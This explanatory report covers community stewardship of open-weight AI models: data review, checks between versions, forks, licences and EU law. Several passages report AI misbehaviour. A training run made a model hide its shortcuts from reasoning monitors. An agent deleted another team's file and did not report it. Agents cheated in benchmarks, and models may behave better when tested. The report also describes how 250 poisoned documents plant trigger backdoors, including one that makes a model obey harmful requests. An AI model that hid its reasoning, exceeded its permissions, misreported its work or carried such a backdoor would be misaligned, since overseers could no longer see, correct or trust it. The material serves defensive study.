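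By the end of the run, the model had become more secretive about its shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

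This was a small run that did not feed into any product. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them in the small run. A community could easily make the same mistake deliberately, because members who read alarming reasoning might vote to penalise it. They would then lose one of their best ways of noticing bad behaviour.

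Reviewers can at least read the training data. Google DeepMind researchers found that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They warn that this may not hold for other models. If it does, a community with little time should probably read the example answers first, because there are far fewer of them than pretraining documents.

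### Poisoned contributions

Reading the data is much harder if a contributor is trying to hide something in it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many malicious documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise write normally. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

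Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total, so adding more good data is a poor defence.

The gibberish is harmless, and we don't know whether 250 documents would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger. But the researchers also used poisoned examples to teach a more dangerous behaviour. After further training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights obeyed harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had planted it.

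This means one volunteer could contribute enough text to a project to plant a backdoor. Suppose a project has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has only a 2.5% chance of finding a poisoned one. But if the project records who sent each document, and all 250 came from a volunteer who sent 10,000, a reviewer who reads 100 of that volunteer's documents at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one.

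That calculation holds only if the reviewer recognises a poisoned document, which is easy with gibberish and harder with a subtly wrong answer. An attacker could also spread the documents over 250 accounts. A project could limit this by accepting only small amounts of data from newcomers until someone has reviewed their work, but it would then get less data from honest people.

### Checks between versions

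A fixed test suite is the easiest check. The community writes prompts for each rule, records what a good answer looks like, and runs the same prompts on every version. OpenAI does this with its own models. In February 2025 it reported that they followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024, and it said it would keep adding cases from real use. Some rules are hard to test this way. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against published specifications, includes the category "No opinions or emotions" but also "Imitate accents tastefully". An ordinary program can't judge whether an accent is tasteful, and if an AI does the judging, its idea of taste becomes part of the standard.

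A developer can train a model to pass a public test, intentionally or not, so the community also needs hidden tests. Open weights help because testers can run the model on their own machines without showing its developer the questions, whereas every question to a closed model passes through the company's servers. The testers must still keep the questions secret from colleagues who prepare the training data, and replace them if they leak. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual.

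Signed data records can reveal changes made to data between approval and training. Each contributor signs a digital fingerprint of the data they send, and the project publishes a list of the fingerprints it has approved. Anyone who has the data can check whether it matches the list. A signature shows which account sent a document, but it can't show whether the document is safe or whether the developer trained on anything else.

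To check what the developer trained on, somebody would have to repeat at least part of the training. Souly and colleagues did this for research by resuming the training of an open model, Pythia, from a copy saved halfway through. They could do this because Pythia's makers had published the code, the saved copies and the training software's internal state. A community could use the same method to find out what a suspicious batch of data does, by training once with it and once without. It can't do this for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer has published the weights but not the training process.

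Outside evaluators have no stake in passing the model. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that puts leading models through 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat in repeated runs of 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a range that wide, buyers can clearly learn something useful from independent tests. But Gray Swan chose what to test, and a community with unusual values would have to commission tests of its own rules.

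### One change from draft to release

Suppose a group of clinics and patient organisations looks after an open health model. A nurse notices that it refuses 40% (an invented figure) of questions about the normal dose of common painkillers.

1. **Draft.** She proposes that the model give the standard adult dose and say when to call a doctor. She adds a prediction that refusals will fall below 5% in the next version without more dangerous answers. The idea comes from *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a voting platform where a proposal can include a measurable prediction that members check later. The draft could fail here if "common painkillers" is too vague.
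2. **Debate.** Members suggest difficult cases, such as a parent asking about a baby or a user who has said he wants to die. They agree that the model should not give doses to the second user. They may still miss the case that later causes harm.
3. **Vote.** A random panel of 100 patients passes the rule by 64 to 36. The result means little if the organisers described the risks unfairly or if most of the people they invited declined.
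4. **Training examples.** Volunteers write 3,000 example answers. They could misunderstand the rule, and an attacker among them could plant a backdoor.
5. **Training.** The developer trains a new version. It could use examples that nobody approved, or the approved ones could change the model's behaviour on other subjects.
6. **Testing.** Refusals fall to 3%, as the nurse predicted. On 200 hidden prompts from users who mention suicide, the new version gives a dose four times and the old one did so once. Such a small difference could be chance, so the testers run 2,000 prompts and get 41 against 9. The new version really is worse. A project that ran only the first 200 prompts might have released it.
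7. **Second attempt.** Volunteers add examples of users in danger, the developer trains again, and the model passes. If this happens too many times, the hidden tests stop being a fair check, because the examples start to resemble them.
8. **Release.** The developer publishes the weights. The file could differ from the one that passed, so the testers compare fingerprints. They also collect complaints, because users will ask things that nobody thought to test.

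Researchers and companies have tried many of these steps, but separately:

| Step | Closest trial | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Members debate cases and vote | Botender | It changed instructions, not weights |
| A public sample writes rules that go into training | Collective Constitutional AI | A direct test of whether the model followed them |
| Public input changes a specification in use | OpenAI's 2025 survey | A public vote on the changes |
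| Each version takes the same tests | OpenAI's tests of Model Spec adherence | Independence from the developer |
| Someone repeats part of the training | Souly and colleagues' work with Pythia | It was a study of attacks, not a check before a release |
| Outsiders test the model | Gray Swan's tracker | Rules that a community had chosen |

None of these trials gave outsiders the power to stop a release when a model failed. A project could borrow Apache's rule that at least three committee members must test a release themselves and vote for it. Three testers from different organisations would run the hidden tests and sign the fingerprint of the weights that passed. This would cost far less than training. It would work only if the developer agreed to wait for their signatures, because whoever holds the weights can publish them without the testers' approval.

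## Does stewardship survive forks, takeovers and the loss of founders?

Suppose the developer of the health model agrees not to publish anything until three independent testers have approved it. The agreement works only as long as the developer honors it, and a new owner might not. It also doesn't bind people who have already downloaded the model. A community can therefore lose control of its project, and even if it keeps control, other people can still change their copies.

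### Forks as a threat and as a way out

Anyone who dislikes how an open-source project's leaders run it can copy the code and continue under different rules. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, quotes the programmer David Wheeler, who compared such a fork to a parliamentary "vote of no confidence", because the people who start it ask everyone else to abandon the current leaders. This happened to XFree86, which many Linux computers once used to display windows. After it adopted a licence incompatible with the GPL, developers and companies moved to X.org, a fork created in 2004, and XFree86 died out.

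Leaders who know that contributors can fork a project have a good reason to listen to them. But people can also fork a project to escape a fair decision. In 2014 Debian's technical committee chose a new program, systemd, to start the operating system and manage its services. Debian had followed its own rules, but those rules didn't bind people who left, and some opponents created Devuan, a version of Debian without systemd.

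Keeping a software fork going mainly takes time and skill. Keeping a model fork close to the frontier also takes data and an expensive training run, so the threat of a fork puts little pressure on a bad steward. Removing a safeguard is cheap, though, so people can still easily fork a model to escape a good steward's rules.

### After the founder leaves

Most open-source projects start with one person in charge. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) examines how written rules develop as projects move towards shared control, using the first and latest governance files of 637 GitHub projects, up to 2022. The researchers used software to split each file into statements about who may or must do what, then grouped the roles and actions into types.

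The later files named an average of 3.95 types of role, up from 3.46, and 4.46 types of action, up from 3.86. More than half of each increase disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of statements, so the increases came partly from the files being longer. The share of statements about oversight bodies rose from 1.6% to 2.7%, while the share about project leaders did not clearly change. Projects seem to have kept their leaders and added other roles around them.

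This is weak evidence that community control lasts. The comparison depends on only the 279 of 637 projects that had versions from different days. The study also examined what projects wrote, not whether people followed the rules or the projects survived.

Debian is better evidence, because its developers have followed their rules for decades. Ian Murdock founded the project in 1993 and gave up the leadership in 1996. The move to elected leaders began in 1997, according to Noori and colleagues, and the developers still hold an election every year. Debian has had many leaders since Murdock stepped down, and the project continued after he died in 2015. The leader's limited power probably helps, since a bad leader can't do much damage in a year. But Debian is one unusually successful project, and it has never had to pay for a training run.

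A project can also survive its founder without elections. Bram Moolenaar led the text editor Vim from 1991 until he died in 2023, and long-standing contributors then took over. Noori and colleagues cite research in which the most successful online game communities gave their administrators more power. Debian and Vim both had other people who already knew the software well.

The next leaders of a model project would also have to take over its hidden tests, its account passwords and the agreement with whoever supplies the computers. Even if the project followed its constitution in choosing a new leader, a donor could still stop lending it chips.

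### When the owner changes the terms

Many open-source programs belong to one company, which may be able to release new versions under a more restrictive licence. Foster counted about 18 projects whose companies had done this since 2018. The companies often complain that cloud providers make money from the software without doing their share of the work. *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), which Foster wrote with Matt Germonprez, finds that companies use such accusations to justify changing the rules on their own.

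HashiCorp owned Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, and its employees wrote nearly all of the code. In August 2023, HashiCorp changed the licence. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking it to reverse the change, and a group of users then launched a fork called OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation. In OpenTofu's first year, 31 people made at least five commits each. None of them had contributed to Terraform before, so they had to learn the code from scratch.

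Redis is a database that keeps data in memory for speed. In the year before its licence changed, 12 regular contributors from outside the company behind it made 54% of the commits. The company had promised in 2018 to keep the old licence, but dropped it on 20 March 2024. In the next six months, nobody outside the company made five or more commits.

Redis contributors launched a fork, Valkey, eight days after Redis changed its license. In Valkey's first year, 52 people from 13 companies made at least five commits each, including 22 who had worked on Redis (Foster, 2026, *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*).

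Elastic, which had restricted the licence of its search engine Elasticsearch in 2021, added an open-source licence again in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025. The forks may have put pressure on both companies, but Foster's figures can't show why they changed their minds. She also cites a RedMonk analyst who found no evidence that relicensing had improved companies' financial results, which would be a reason to reverse it even without a fork.

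Valkey is still gaining users. Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) reports that the government's cloud platform has given existing users until 15 January 2027 to switch. The blogger Vivian Voss attributes much of the fork's success to how easy it is to switch, because Valkey can read Redis's files and existing programs can connect to it without changes.

Another Redis fork, Redict, failed to attract enough people and closed in November 2026. According to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026), its founder, Drew DeVault, advised users to move to Valkey rather than return to Redis. He thinks the agreement that Redis contributors sign could let the company change the licence again.

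In 2024 Foster could find only five lasting forks of the relicensed projects, so users can't count on getting one. Some forks also depend heavily on a single company. Employees of one firm, Spacelift, wrote more than half of OpenTofu's new code in its first year, and Amazon's staff wrote about 80% of the new code in OpenSearch, its fork of Elasticsearch. That share fell to 63% before Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation in 2024.

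A new owner can restrict a project without changing its licence. After Broadcom bought VMware, which owned Bitnami, it put Bitnami's free ready-to-run software packages behind a paywall. Perforce, which owns the server-management tool Puppet, moved Puppet's development into private, which led to a fork called OpenVox. Foster recommends choosing projects that belong to neutral foundations and have maintainers from several organisations. A community should settle these arrangements early, while the owner still wants its help.

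### Meta closes one model and opens another

Llama's users had much less power than Redis's contributors. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, mainly for its own products, although Fortune (2026) reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. Very few Llama users could afford to train a successor, but users could switch to another developer's open model, such as Qwen or Gemma. AI Central argues that the field coped with Meta's departure because five other large laboratories already offered competitive models.

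Meta soon published weights again. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and a more restrictive licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave this model extra safety training because its weights would be public. A few days before that release, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed.

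Meta went from closed to partly open in about six months. Competition from other open models may have influenced the company, and that is also a form of discipline. But competition mainly rewards what customers want, so it can push a developer to publish better models without giving the developer any reason to keep a safety rule that customers find annoying.

### A fork that drops a safeguard

Suppose the clinics and patient organisations call their health model Salus and register the name as a trademark. Salus doesn't give painkiller doses to a user who has said he wants to die. A start-up finds that the model also refuses nurses who are only quoting a patient. The start-up trains Salus on a few hundred examples in which it always answers, and publishes the result as Salus Unlocked.

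The group can use its **trademark** to object that people will mistake Salus Unlocked for an official version. The start-up gives in and renames its model DoseBot. Mozilla used this power in 2006, when it told Debian to stop using the name Firefox for a modified version of the browser. Debian kept the code and called it Iceweasel for about ten years. The new name helps clinics that trust Salus avoid the fork, but DoseBot still answers the suicidal user.

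Next, the group asks the **hosting site** to remove DoseBot. If the site agrees, fewer people will come across the model. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had made by training an EleutherAI model on posts from an abusive message board. But removing a model doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and DoseBot's makers could upload it to another site.

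The group keeps some influence for longer by releasing updates. Six months later, it releases a version of Salus that covers a newly discovered drug interaction, and the start-up must adapt the new version or fall behind. In ordinary software, copying changes from the original gets harder as a fork diverges, but the start-up can reuse its few hundred examples to adapt the new weights. It doesn't need the group for security fixes, because the maintainers of vLLM, which runs both models, publish those for everyone.

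The licence doesn't help the group if it allows any use, as open-source licences do. The most effective response may be to fix the fault that led to the fork. If the group trains Salus to distinguish a nurse's question from a suicidal user's, most of DoseBot's customers will have no reason to prefer DoseBot. The fork will then have led to improvements in Salus, though the group never gained control over DoseBot.

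### Licences that restrict use

The group could instead have chosen a licence that forbids harmful uses. BigScience wrote one for BLOOM in 2022, called a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). Anyone may use, change and share BLOOM, except for 13 listed purposes, such as exploiting children or spreading false information in order to harm others. People who pass on the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions. Users are also asked to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

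It is hard to write a list of forbidden uses that suits every later project. BLOOM's list forbids medical advice, so it would have ruled out Salus as well as DoseBot.

Under Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement, users must accept a policy on permitted uses, and products must display the words "Built with Muse" (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). The terms also cover derivative models and the text the model produces. Meta had a similar naming rule for Llama, and Lambert writes that "almost no one complies" with such rules. He calls the new licence "unproven in court" and expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

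No well-known court ruling has enforced a RAIL's restrictions on use. Courts have enforced ordinary open-source licences based on copyright in the code, but copyright may not protect weights. A model's owner could also sue for breach of contract, but would first have to find out who broke the terms.

A license violation can be hard to stop even when it is public. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said its terms forbade this, but it could not take the weights back.

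These licences can still influence organisations that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. A hospital might reject DoseBot if using it broke the Salus licence. The licences are unlikely to deter someone who wants the model for a crime, because that person has already decided to break a more serious law.

### Ostrom's principles and a published model

Elinor Ostrom found that communities could look after fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. The table applies them to Salus.

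| Ostrom's principle | In the Salus project | For copies of Salus |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The group knows who its members are | Anyone can have a copy |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Clinics can add rules for their own country | Each holder can adapt the model, well or badly |
| A say for people affected by the rules | A panel of patients votes | The holder decides alone |
| Monitoring | Testers check each version | Outsiders can check only public copies |
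| Graduated penalties | A warning, then loss of access, then expulsion | The group must first identify the holder |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A committee hears complaints | The holder can ignore the committee |
| Outside respect for the right to organise | The law recognises the group | The group's legal rights over the weights are uncertain |
| Layers of organisation for large systems | National groups send members to a joint board | None of the layers controls a private copy |

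Boundaries, monitoring and penalties depend on each other. A fishing village can see a stranger's boat, warn its owner, fine him if he returns, and eventually ban him. The Salus group can't warn the owner of a copy on a private server because it can't see the copy, and even a ban would have little effect on someone who already has the file.

A model also differs from a fishery because copying it doesn't use it up. A model project can still run out of maintainers' time, computing power and public trust in its name, and Ostrom's principles are much more useful for protecting these. For example, if one account floods the project with poor patches, maintainers can see who sent them, ask the sender to stop and eventually block the account.

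### What European law asks of stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, creates a legal category called the "open-source software steward". The European Commission describes stewards as organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable, but don't place it on the market themselves. Foundations such as Apache's probably qualify. A steward must be a legal entity, which excludes lone volunteers such as Lasse Collin, the maintainer of xz. A company that sells an open-source product counts as its manufacturer and has heavier duties.

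Under Article 24, *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (European Union, 2024), a steward must:

- write a security policy that promotes safe development and explains how developers should handle flaws
- cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy if they give a reason for asking
- report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, to the extent that the steward takes part in development
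- report severe security incidents that affect the systems it provides to developers

According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act's reporting rules, which set a 24-hour deadline, took effect on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Sorena's *FAQ item index* applies the same dates to stewards. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules, so they will have to rely mostly on cooperation.

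The Act would help if attackers were exploiting a flaw in the software around Salus, but it isn't designed for a model that gives dangerous advice. It also defines open-source software as having openly shared source code that everyone may use and change, so releasing only the weights, under a licence like Meta's, probably doesn't make the publisher a steward. Supporting Salus doesn't make the group responsible for a fork that somebody else develops, either.

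### When control of the main version is enough

Stewards decide what goes into the version they publish. Most people will probably use that version if it has a trusted name, good tests and regular updates. Stewards can't control every copy, and how much this matters depends on who would cause harm.

Suppose 100,000 people use Salus or DoseBot, and the safeguard prevents serious harm to one in 10,000 of its users. Without it, we would expect ten people to be seriously harmed. If 98% use Salus and the other 2,000 use DoseBot, the expected number falls to 0.2. The stewards have prevented almost all the harm without controlling the fork, assuming that DoseBot's users are much like Salus's users.

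That assumption fails if the danger comes from people who want to do harm. Suppose a model could help someone start an epidemic, and three of its 100,000 users would try. Those three would look for the version without the safeguard, so persuading 98% of users to choose the official version might not stop any of them.

Some forks fall between these cases, as when a hospital uses DoseBot without its patients knowing. The Salus group has no authority over that hospital, but a medical regulator does. Regulators can deal with organisations that run a fork openly, even if they can't find every private copy.

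Like the painkiller rule, much of what a community might want from its model is valuable even if a few people use a version without it. Examples include honest answers, fair treatment of minorities and support for screen readers. But for harm that one determined person could cause, the important decision comes before publication, when the developer can still remove dangerous knowledge from the training data or keep the weights private.
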